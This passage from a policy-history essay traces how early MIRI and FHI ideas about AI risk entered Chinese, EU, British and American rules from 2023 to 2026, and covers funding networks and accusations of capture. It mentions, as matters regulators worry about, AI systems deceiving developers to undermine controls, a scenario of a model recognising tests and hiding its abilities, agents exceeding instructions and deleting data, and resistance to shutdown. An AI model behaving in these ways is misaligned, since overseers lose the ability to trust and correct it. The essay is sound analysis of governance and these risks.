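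Zhang and colleagues argue that company safety frameworks would fit the first two phases. A developer would decide in advance which capabilities require stronger safeguards, then test regularly for signs that a model was approaching them. They want Chinese regulators to make such frameworks compulsory, along with tests for catastrophic risk. Their proposal shows what the law still lacked in 2026. The emergency system sets out how officials should prepare for an AI disaster, but doesn't require developers to find out whether their models could cause one.

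China's AI risk policy faced a small test in early 2026, when companies and local governments rushed to use OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act on a user's computer. The national emergency centre warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security. The industry alliance told organisations to watch for abnormal behaviour and shut the agent down if they found any. Officials could use rules for cybersecurity and accidents to respond to an AI system that exceeded its instructions, without needing a theory of superintelligence.

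### The China AI Safety and Development Association

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to the Western safety institutes. An official list of events, quoted in DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". The fullest account, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), draws on interviews with dozens of people. It found that the association was a coalition of existing bodies centred on Tsinghua University, with no apparent staff or budget of its own. The British institute, by comparison, had more than 100 full-time staff and about £50 million a year.

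The association mainly represents China in talks abroad. It doesn't test models itself, but several of its members do, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by an American think tank, had already identified most of these bodies as doing similar work to the British and American institutes. Chinese bodies were thus doing some of this work before the association existed, but China took the idea of a single national counterpart from abroad.

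The association seems to describe itself differently to English and Chinese readers. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first. The English version of a proposal circulated at the launch includes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version provides for early warning but has no thresholds, so someone comparing the English text with Western policies would find a similarity that is missing from the Chinese.

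Its influence is uncertain. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has said it has government support, but Singer and colleagues couldn't establish which part of the government supports it. Geopolitechs expected a new China-backed international body to replace it as the country's main voice on AI safety (*China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*).

### Contacts with foreign scientists

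The people behind the association had spent years in contact with Western researchers. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who won the Turing Award, is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In October 2023, Xue Lan, who chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 ethical norms, co-wrote a paper on extreme risks from AI with Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. That month in Oxford, Yao and other Chinese scientists signed a joint statement with Western colleagues.

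Some of these meetings came shortly before a change in Chinese practice. In March 2024 the scientists met in Beijing and recommended red lines for AI development. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, signed the recommendations, and two months later Zhipu became the first company in China to sign the Seoul commitments. In June the American physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, raised the idea of a Chinese safety institute at a Beijing conference, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. In September Yao and Xue signed a statement asking governments to prepare for AI emergencies, five months before AI appeared in the national emergency plan.

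The order of events is weaker evidence in the last case because officials had already called for AI early warning and emergency measures in the 2017 plan. The scientists may have persuaded them to treat AI as a more urgent case for an existing system. The Zhipu example is stronger evidence because the same person took part in both steps, though a company seeking foreign customers would also have had a commercial reason to sign.

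Singer and colleagues conclude that ideas about AI safety spread to China from abroad and took a form that suited its politics. But Chinese scientists' sincerity doesn't establish the government's motives. Sheehan points out that officials had repeatedly worried about being excluded from international rule-making. Signing the Bletchley declaration kept China in the discussion without imposing new duties, and a national safety association could serve the same purpose.

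### How independent were China's policies?

Before 2023 China had a registry, compulsory assessments and a general promise to keep AI under control, but none of the four policy ideas in its Western form. It might eventually have developed them independently. The United States and Britain had hardly any such policies before 2023 either, and Chinese developers trailed the leading American companies, so Chinese officials had less reason to test for dangers that only the most advanced models might pose. By the time they had more reason, they could have copied American and British versions.

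China then added AI to its emergency plans and extended its standards, both methods it already used. By early 2026 it had not set a numerical compute threshold or required developers to test for catastrophic capabilities. China's record is therefore evidence that registration, content assessment and emergency planning originated independently, but it gives little support to the view that any government facing advanced AI would have arrived at capability thresholds on its own.

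The origin of the concern about control is harder to settle. The best evidence that it arose independently is the committee's 2021 call for permanent human control, two years before the Bletchley summit. A state that wants to control its information and technology has its own reasons to want control of AI. But Gao's paper on the intelligence explosion also came out in 2021, so the older theory had already reached scientists who advised the government.

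## Early MIRI and FHI ideas missing from the policy texts of 2023–2025

The early theory that reached official texts in China, Europe and the United States was mostly a short list of dangers. MIRI and FHI had written at least as much about other subjects, such as which goals to give a machine and how it should make decisions. Identifying which of their ideas are missing from policy, and why, helps show how much of the theory governments and companies used.

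### How the search worked

The comparison covers these texts:

- Biden's order, the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023)
- *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023)
- the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice
- the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)
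- California's SB 53
- the first safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

This section looks for nine early MIRI and FHI ideas in the policy texts. Four are dangers: loss of control, deception, self-replication and automated AI research. The others are coherent extrapolated volition, decision theory, the orthogonality thesis, provably friendly design and the singleton. Provably friendly design aimed for a mathematical proof that a system would keep good goals. A singleton is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a world government or a superintelligent machine.

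Synonyms count as matches, because few officials would write "orthogonality" in a law and a search for only the theorists' own words would miss too much. "Propagation" counts as self-replication, "evasion of human oversight" as loss of control, and models that train other models as a partial match for automated AI research. Any reference to what people would want if they were better informed would count as coherent extrapolated volition, and any statement that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals would count as orthogonality.

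A policy text that uses the same word in a different sense does not count as containing the idea. For example, the governments at Bletchley warned about "deceptive content", but they meant false material that AI can generate, not a model that deceives its operators.

Showing that an idea is missing from a text requires reading all of it, so the table lists absences only for Biden's order, the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul commitments. The other texts serve only as evidence that an idea is present.

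| Outcome | Early idea | Closest match in the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Coherent extrapolated volition | "Alignment with human intent" in the Bletchley declaration |
| Absent | Decision theory | None |
| Absent | Orthogonality | None stated, though talk of alignment may assume it |
| Absent | Singleton | A passage on dominant firms in Biden's order |
| Absent | Provably friendly design | A mathematical guarantee of privacy in Biden's order |
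| Translated | Loss of control | Biden's order, Bletchley declaration, AI Act, Code of Practice, SB 53 |
| Translated | Deception | Biden's order, Code of Practice, SB 53 |
| Translated | Self-replication | Biden's order, AI Act, Code of Practice, Anthropic's first policy |
| Partly translated | Automated AI research | Google DeepMind's framework; a phrase in the AI Act |

### How the surviving ideas changed

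The ideas that survived often came with weak requirements. Biden's order mentions deception only in its definition of the models it covers. Until NIST had written guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had conducted on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. The list did not include deception. The order did not require new tests, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had no results to report.

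California went further in regulating deception in 2025. SB 53 requires a developer to notify the state within 15 days of discovering that a model has used deception to undermine the developer's controls, if the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The rule covers behavior loosely related to Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it applies only after someone has discovered the deception.

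The companies' Seoul commitments name no particular danger and leave each company to decide which severe risks to consider. Ministers were more specific in a separate statement at the end of the summit, in which 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The ministers' examples included models that evade human oversight through deception or "autonomous replication and adaptation". Kinniment and colleagues had used that exact phrase for their tests at ARC Evals less than ten months earlier, so it is very unlikely that diplomats invented it independently.

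Good based his 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion on automated AI research, but Biden's order, the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul commitments don't mention it. Recital 110 of the AI Act refers only briefly to models "training other models", which could describe a routine technique such as distillation. Companies took the idea more seriously. Google DeepMind included machine-learning research among its critical capabilities in May 2024, and Anthropic added a similar threshold that October.

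### Why the other ideas are missing

A rule needs something that a company or an official can check. The Seoul commitments specify that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Recital 111 of the AI Act likewise calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" to evaluate a model's capabilities. Nobody could apply such a test to coherent extrapolated volition. To check whether a system was pursuing what humanity would want if it knew more, testers would first have to know what that was.

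Measurement can't be the whole explanation, however, because an idea that nobody can measure can still enter a law if something measurable triggers the duty. Britain's Government Office for Science reported in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a discussion paper of October 2023, that controllability and alignment were difficult to quantify. The governments at Bletchley mentioned both anyway, because their declaration imposed no duties. Biden's drafters included evasion of human control in a definition but used a count of computing operations to determine who had to report.

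Yudkowsky's controlled ascent included a number, a count of unconfirmed changes, but that was not enough because officials in 2023 had no system to apply it to. Decision theory had the same problem. MIRI studied programs that reason explicitly about their own copies and successors, but GPT-4's developers had trained a network on text and had no obvious place to install a particular decision theory.

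A danger can enter a policy before it exists, as long as testers have a model that can attempt something like it. No model in 2023 could reliably self-replicate, but ARC could give GPT-4 the task and see where it got stuck. Testers could not look for a singleton this way, because the word describes who governs the world rather than what a model can do. Biden's order treats concentrated power as a matter of ordinary competition policy, addressing dominant firms' use of chips, computing power and data against competitors.

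The orthogonality thesis has a different problem. It is a claim about which minds are possible, so a company can't comply with it or break it. By contrast, recital 114 of the AI Act, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, requires providers to test their models and document the tests. Orthogonality could only have appeared as a reason for such a duty, in a preamble or a recital, and legislators seldom give such abstract reasons.

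The literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* distinguishes between defining AI terms to build the technology, to study its effects, and to regulate it. A term that suits one purpose may not suit another, and MIRI's vocabulary was mostly for people building AI. The review also points out that courts in many jurisdictions give legal terms their ordinary meaning. A judge might well take "friendly AI" in a law to mean AI that is pleasant to use.

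Provably friendly design offers the clearest test of these explanations, because Biden's order does contain a provable guarantee. It concerns differential privacy, a way of publishing facts about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about one person. In its standard form, the guarantee is

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

M is the method that produces the published result, D and D′ are databases that differ in one person's record, and S is any set of possible results. The number ε limits how much that record can change the probability of a result. If ε is 0.1, including the record can make a given result at most about 10.5% more likely.

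Biden's order gave NIST a year to write guidelines for evaluating differential-privacy guarantees. The drafters were therefore willing to use a mathematical proof when it concerned a defined, quantified property and applied to existing methods. MIRI had no comparable proof to offer. Its 2015 paper "Corrigibility" presented no satisfactory design even for a shutdown button, and no one knew how to prove anything similar about the goals of a large neural network.

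Another reason these ideas are missing is that MIRI concentrated on research for most of its history and made little effort to draft laws or persuade officials. In 2001 Yudkowsky had argued against regulating AI at all. But orthogonality is missing too, and it came mainly from FHI, which had a governance programme with contacts in companies and governments. Better lobbying might have brought some ideas to officials' attention without making them usable in policy.

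In 2016 Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote "Safely Interruptible Agents", about designing learning systems that don't resist interruption. Armstrong had also co-written the corrigibility paper with MIRI researchers. The British discussion paper cites "Safely Interruptible Agents" but not the corrigibility paper. One citation is slight evidence, but it fits the broader pattern in which early concerns reached officials through people working on machine learning.

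### What the background papers kept

The British discussion paper contains much more early theory than any of the policy texts. It draws on consultations with more than 50 experts, and its title page describes it as "Not a statement of government policy". The paper lists evading shutdown, self-replication, self-improvement and situational awareness among the abilities that could make an existential threat more likely. It also suggests "tripwires", a term Bostrom used in nearly the same sense, to detect misalignment and shut a system down.

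One of the paper's five scenarios for 2030 closely resembles the argument of *Superintelligence*. A company releases a system that passes every agreed check, but evaluators suspect that it recognises their tests and hides its abilities. Cautious tests suggest that it may be able to improve itself, and some researchers fear that it could set off the uncontrolled development of a superintelligence.

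The paper's references are a poor guide to where this came from. It cites Bostrom twice, for surveys of when experts expected AI to reach certain abilities. It cites more recent work, including a 2023 post on LessWrong, on how AI could lead to catastrophe. It also notes that many experts considered an existential threat very unlikely, and that some feared attention to it would distract from present harms. Its listed advisers include Shahar Avin and Anton Korinek, who had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*, but also Jack Stilgoe, who complained that the industry had set the summit's agenda.

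About a week later, the Bletchley declaration reduced all this to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A likely reason is that 28 countries and the EU had to agree on the wording. The declaration imposed no legal duties that could explain the change. The Office for Science could describe a disputed scenario and add that many experts rejected it, but the governments needed a phrase they could all accept, and "issues of control" could cover anything from a superintelligent machine to faulty software.

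The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, preserves more of the argument. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. It distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI systems and stop supervising them, from active loss of control, in which an AI system works to undermine human control. Omohundro and Bostrom had written mostly about the active kind. The report lists deception, autonomous replication and AI development among the abilities that could contribute to active loss of control.

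Bengio and his colleagues explained the danger through machine learning. Developers might reward the wrong behaviour, or a model might learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later. Like earlier accounts by Christiano and Cotra, this explains how an AI could come to have a goal its developers didn't intend, which the orthogonality thesis does not. They also reported sharp disagreement about how likely loss of control was, and made no policy recommendations. A second edition in February 2026 still included it among the risks.

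These papers show that officials had access to the theory. They are weaker evidence that officials acted on it, because a government can publish a survey of expert opinion without accepting every opinion in it.

### What MIRI asked for after it turned to policy

By 2023 Yudkowsky no longer thought legislators should stay out of AI. In his *Time* article of 29 March, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He wanted governments to shut down large computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and set a ceiling on training computation that would fall as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he thought others should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike.

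MIRI followed him in January 2024, when it announced that policy and public communication would take priority over technical research. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft sets limits in the same unit as the adopted rules, but the limits are much lower and the consequences for exceeding them are harsher.

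| Measure | Training operations | What happens above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty, lower threshold | 10^22 | Training only under monitoring |
| MIRI's draft treaty, upper threshold | 10^24 | Training prohibited |
| AI Act | 10^25 | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| Biden's order | 10^26 | Reports to the government |

MIRI's upper limit is one-twentieth of the estimated computation used for GPT-4. At the rental price and efficiency that put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $140 million, a run of 10^24 would cost about $1.4 million. Many companies and some universities could afford that, so the treaty also covers hardware. Clusters with the power of more than 16 H100 chips would have to be in monitored facilities. If 16 such chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, they would need

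10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years, to reach the upper limit. The restriction on clusters would therefore make it hard to break the limit on training in secret.

None of the adopted measures prohibits training above a fixed size. The closest is the Seoul commitment, in which companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, whereas MIRI wanted governments to impose one limit on everyone before anybody built a dangerous system.

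The treaty can't be a source for policies that governments adopted before November 2025. Yudkowsky's article came before Biden's order, but by then others were also proposing to regulate computation, and the order's wording suggests it drew on Anderljung and colleagues. If anything, MIRI seems to have borrowed from governance researchers, who developed the idea of a threshold based on counting operations, and then used it for a much more drastic purpose.

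The treaty also shows that the explanations for the missing ideas are incomplete. Its central rule is measurable, applies to existing hardware and imposes a clear legal duty, and MIRI promoted it, yet governments have not adopted it. Scher and his colleagues acknowledged that the political will did not exist. Even when officials can turn an idea into a rule, they must believe its benefits justify the sacrifices, and an indefinite halt would involve far greater sacrifices than a reporting requirement.

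### Absent words and absent influence

A book can persuade an official even if the rule that official then writes uses none of its words. For example, the White House commitments of July 2023 included testing for self-replication but left out the older argument about power-seeking that OpenAI had given for such tests.

Orthogonality may have had a similar hidden influence. The phrase "alignment with human intent" implies that a very capable model might not do what people intend, which is close to what Bostrom and Armstrong had argued. But engineers could have learned this from often seeing trained systems find unwanted ways to score well. The wording doesn't show whether the drafters had the argument or the engineering experience in mind.

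A better test for hidden influence is whether a provision would make sense without the idea. Asking a chatbot's maker about self-replication would be odd unless someone feared losing control of the chatbot, or at least feared that it could spread like a computer worm. But decision theory, coherent extrapolated volition and the singleton do not help explain any provision in Biden's order, the Bletchley declaration or the Seoul commitments. This is good evidence that those three texts did not put MIRI's research programme into practice, though MIRI and FHI may still have helped persuade people that losing control of AI was worth worrying about.

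## Competing accounts of who deserves the credit

People who know this history disagree about who brought the policies about. Open Philanthropy, which has financed much of the field, credits MIRI with describing the danger when few others paid attention. Anthropic credits the responsible scaling policy to ARC Evals, a group that worked closely with AI companies. Jack Stilgoe and other critics think the industry set the agenda in its own interest. Another account gives none of these groups much credit, because ChatGPT made politicians want to act and they would have adopted almost any proposal that was ready. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that AI had become one of the hottest topics in Congress since ChatGPT's release, and that new think tanks had opened to influence the response.

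### What the later toolmakers thought of MIRI

The best evidence that early theory contributed to later policy ideas comes from people who had a low opinion of MIRI's research. In 2016, while deciding how much money to give MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked for five of the institute's best recent results and sought reviews from eight outside academics and four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). One staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme.

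The reviewers were mostly unimpressed. Open Philanthropy compared the five results to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind GPT-4 and Claude, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year and gave $500,000 instead.

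Open Philanthropy gave that much partly because its advisers and staff generally agreed that MIRI deserved recognition for its early work on value alignment, the problem of giving machines goals that people would endorse. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI was writing about the problem in depth as early as 2001, and believed that very few others were giving it much attention then. It also said that conversations with MIRI had contributed to its own decision to work on AI risk. It gave MIRI this explicit credit despite having just found fault with most of what MIRI had shown it. In the same review, it said that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, so some of MIRI's influence may have harmed its cause.

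Three of the four advisers later helped create the organisations behind responsible scaling policies. Christiano founded ARC, and Amodei and Olah co-founded Anthropic. In 2016 the group had accepted much of MIRI's description of the problem but doubted its approach to solving it. The 2023 policies likewise include the dangers MIRI described but not its research programme. However, the review reports the group's general view, and Christiano tended to be more optimistic about MIRI's work than the others.

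### Where five people had worked

Careers provide another test of the claims for early theorists and for researchers close to the companies.

| Person | Link to MIRI or FHI | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Co-wrote a 2013 paper on logic with Yudkowsky | Worked at OpenAI until 2021, founded ARC, helped design RSPs and advised the British taskforce |
| Holden Karnofsky | Ran Open Philanthropy, which funded both institutes | Advised ARC Evals and helped frame RSPs |
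| Luke Muehlhauser | Ran MIRI until 2015 | Joined Open Philanthropy and proposed using training computation to define frontier models |
| Jade Leung | Worked at GovAI while it was part of FHI | Worked at OpenAI, co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* and became the British institute's chief technology officer |
| Toby Shevlane | Worked at GovAI while it was part of FHI | Joined Google DeepMind and led *Model evaluation for extreme risks* |

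All five have some connection to the older institutes, but only Muehlhauser had worked for one while it was developing the early theory. *Frontier AI Regulation* thanks him, which shows that he had contact with its authors but doesn't show what he contributed. Leung and Shevlane came through Allan Dafoe's governance programme, which studied institutions more than machine minds. Both did their best-known policy work after joining companies.

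Christiano fits both accounts. He knew MIRI's ideas well enough to publish with its co-founder, and he later spent years working on machine learning at OpenAI. His job history alone doesn't show which experience led him to test GPT-4 for autonomous replication, but the content of his work is a better guide. His threat model develops an argument Bostrom had made, but MIRI's papers contain nothing comparable to the tasks or the software for running them.

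A former employer is therefore mainly evidence that someone had the chance to learn an idea. It can also make an alternative explanation less likely. For example, Leung's move from GovAI to OpenAI and then to the British institute makes it hard to believe that the institute had to discover dangerous-capability tests for itself. But Rishi Sunak and his advisers had changed the organisation's purpose before she joined, so her career can't explain that decision.

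### Where the money came from

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By October 2023 it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI, according to Matsakis. It funded all four organisations that come up most often in this history.

| Recipient | Grants | Dates |
|---|---|---|
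| MIRI | At least $6.9 million | 2016–2019 |
| FHI | About $20.4 million | Largest award in July 2018 |
| GovAI, in its own name | About $13.0 million | 2020–2025 |
| ARC | About $1.5 million | 2022 |

Open Philanthropy followed its first grant to MIRI with $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It later added another $2.65 million over two years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*).

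More than half of FHI's total came from one set of awards, which Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) dates to July 2018. Open Philanthropy meant part of that money to help FHI keep and attract staff for its AI governance programme, which later became GovAI. The funder had already paid for some of the programme through a 2017 grant. It is therefore hard to separate FHI's money from GovAI's in the early years.

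These amounts correspond poorly to influence on policy. Open Philanthropy dates more than half of GovAI's total to 2024 or 2025, too late to explain a paper published in July 2023. Excluding those grants, GovAI received about $6.1 million in its own name, slightly less than MIRI. ARC received much less than either, yet its replication test probably inspired an item in the White House commitments. Governments did not adopt MIRI's decision theory, despite MIRI's greater funding.

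A grant's stated purpose may also differ from the work that made the recipient influential. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* reproduces the funder's reason for giving ARC $1.25 million, which was to support research on aligning AI with human interests. It doesn't mention tests for dangerous capabilities, though ARC could use general support for those too.

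Sharing a funder is weak evidence that one group took an idea from another, because Open Philanthropy funded so much of the field. Suppose that 90% of pairs of groups share this funder when one has borrowed from the other, and 80% share it when neither has. Learning that two groups share it would raise a 50% suspicion of borrowing to only

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

The money matters more for whether these groups would have existed and had enough staff in 2023. It also means that their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Byline Times (2023) reported that when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Christiano was working for OpenAI, advising Open Philanthropy and living with Karnofsky, its executive director. A reader who found the same idea in documents from OpenAI, ARC and Open Philanthropy could easily count them as three independent sources, even if the idea came from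 a single conversation.

### Fellows in Washington

Some critics think this network reached officials directly. In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The critics feared that the fellows would make Congress focus on an AI apocalypse and neglect other worries, and that leading AI companies would benefit.

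Fortune (2023), summarising the report, called this influence covert. That description is hard to reconcile with a programme named after its funder. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022) lists $2.87 million for that year's fellows, some of their host organisations and the programme's running costs. The public could easily find out about the programme, but perhaps not which fellow had advised on which bill.

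The award dates from January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, so it is good evidence that the network prepared people before politicians wanted them. It is weaker evidence that the fellows determined policy, since Congress, where some of them worked, enacted none of the four ideas in these years. To show their influence, a researcher would need to find a draft that changed after a fellow commented on it.

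The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* claims more specifically that RAND heavily shaped Biden's executive order after taking $25 million from Open Philanthropy. RAND's involvement could help explain passages that don't resemble *Frontier AI Regulation*, such as the lower threshold for biological models. But *Frontier AI Regulation* and RAND could both have influenced the order, and neither the grant nor the general claim of influence shows which passages RAND supplied.

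### Whether the industry set the agenda

Stilgoe was wrong about who coined "frontier AI", but his larger complaint was about the Bletchley agenda. He called the risks on it "mostly imaginary" and wanted governments to discuss people's actual hopes and fears for AI. According to Nerlich, he and others planned a fringe event on subjects including policing, workers' rights and the climate. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies risks from AI, replied that the earliest proper definition of "frontier AI" he could find was in a paper written mostly by people outside OpenAI. This answers the question of authorship well, but a company can benefit from a paper's choice of subject without writing most of the paper.

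Company leaders had access to the British government. New Statesman (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI threatened humanity's existence. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparations for the summit, was on sabbatical from the investment company Entrepreneur First. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, points out that Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in that company. Byline Times asked the responsible department whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and received no answer. This doesn't show that he had one, but a department appointing advisers on AI safety should have been able to say.

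Access can lead to quite different policies. Hassabis also spoke to Keir Starmer's cabinet in November 2024. The New Statesman says ministers agreed on the Labour government's commitment to AI at that meeting. By then the safety institute was a year old, and Labour had still not introduced its promised rules for the most powerful models.

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control, is a stronger charge than access. To establish it, a critic would have to identify a rule that moved towards what companies wanted and show that the companies caused the change. The EU's AI Act is the best case, since the final version lacks the third tier that Google opposed and relies on a code of practice, as Google had suggested. But France, Germany and Italy were also pressing for lighter rules, so Google's request may have changed little.

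Some evidence also counts against a simple version of the charge. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which company employees helped write, discussed licences, but Biden's order required only reports. Licences might have burdened those companies or protected them from new competitors, so their motives can't be inferred from the proposal. But the order does show that the government could take wording from a partly corporate paper without adopting its strictest suggestion.

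David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, made a different accusation of capture in October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes a post in which he blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Anthropic's Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* (The Decoder). *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei rejected the accusation and that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company. An accused company's denial is weak evidence, but few startups could afford the roughly $140 million of computation needed to reach California's threshold, so the threshold mostly protects them from the law Sacks was complaining about.

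Sacks later accused Open Philanthropy of using "propaganda money" to turn Americans against AI. His evidence, as reported by Fortune (2025), was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. That gap can't show what the grants did, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise technology policy. Fortune also printed a defence of the grants as support for "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits.

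*Frontier AI, power, and the public interest*, an academic critique by Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, asks more broadly who defines the agenda of frontier AI and who controls the means of producing it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the people who warned most loudly about existential risk did as much as anyone to speed the industry's growth. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI supports that argument, since money intended to reduce the risk went to a company that became a leading developer. But the grant doesn't show that either organisation wrote rules to favour the company.

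AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that studies automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously but rejects a sole focus on artificial general intelligence. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that such a focus pushes democratic governance, environmental limits and corporate accountability down the agenda. Two later decisions fit this complaint. Britain's institute stopped working on bias in 2025, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI in 2026 while leaving those for general-purpose models on schedule. But the EU presented its delay as simplification, and Britain made its change as it turned towards security. To establish the link, critics would need evidence that officials dropped or delayed this work because of concern about frontier AI.

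### Judging a decision by its result

Open Philanthropy had spent years paying people to prepare for advanced AI before ChatGPT appeared. That makes its strategy look farsighted, but Open Philanthropy did not control the timing. Psychologists use the term "outcome bias" for the mistake of judging a past decision by its result. The classic demonstration is *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988).

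In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a heart operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but the operation killed 8% of patients. His doctor decided to go ahead. Students who read that the operation had succeeded rated the decision 0.85 on average. When they read that the man had died, the average was −0.05, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.

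Each student rated both versions of a case, with other cases in between. This design made it easier to detect small differences but probably reduced the effect, since many students remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Across 140 pairs of cases, they rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the unsuccessful one higher 9% of the time. Seven of the eight students the researchers questioned afterwards said outcomes shouldn't count, and those seven showed the bias too.

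The sample of twenty students was small. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 692 people, without asking anyone to rate both outcomes, and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

Baron and Hershey also tested how people judge decisions about money, which resemble questions about AI policy more closely because people could learn what would have happened otherwise. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice of the $200 at an average of 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if it would have won. They were judging him partly by the result of a gamble he hadn't taken.

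An outcome can still be fair evidence about a decision when the person judging it doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A bad result, for example, may suggest that someone ignored a warning. Outcomes can also improve estimates for similar decisions in future. Neither use justifies treating one fortunate date as proof of good judgement.

If GPT-4 had arrived in 2030, the awards of 2018 would have run out long before, and the fellows of 2022 might have left for other work. FHI closed in 2024. A reviewer in 2029 could easily have called the effort premature, even though Open Philanthropy would have made the grants with the same information it actually had. A fair judgment depends on whether preparing was worth the cost, given the odds of an early arrival that people could reasonably estimate at the time.

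MIRI also deserves to be judged without hindsight. If the first powerful systems had been programs that explicitly reasoned about rewriting their own code, its work on decision theory might now look prescient. Open Philanthropy's advisers allowed for this in 2016, when they said their strongest doubts applied if deep learning succeeded soon. The advisers turned out to be right about the route to the systems that governments had to regulate, but whether it was reasonable to bet on that route depends on the evidence they had in 2016.

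A decision can also look worse in hindsight, even though nothing about it has changed. In November 2023, Biden's order and Anthropic's promise to pause were both in force, and the people who had prepared for them could claim a great success. By March 2026, Trump had revoked the order and Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise.

### What might have happened without them

Whether a decision was wise is separate from whether it made a difference. The difference that a group made to a policy is

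P(policy with the group) − P(policy without it).

A group may have had little effect on policy, even when documents prove that it supplied an idea, if other groups could have supplied the same one. Suppose politicians want a proposal, and each of five independent groups has a 70% chance of having a usable one ready. The chance that at least one group is ready is 1 − 0.3^5, or 99.8%, and removing one group lowers it only to 99.2%. If only two groups are working on the problem, removing one lowers the chance from 91% to 70%.

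By the summer of 2023, Muehlhauser, Yonadav Shavit, Yudkowsky and GovAI had all proposed some version of using training computation in policy, and the White House already had its own interest in chips. The United States would therefore probably have adopted a compute-based reporting requirement without *Frontier AI Regulation*. It is even more likely that the order's wording on control would have been different without the paper, because the two match closely.

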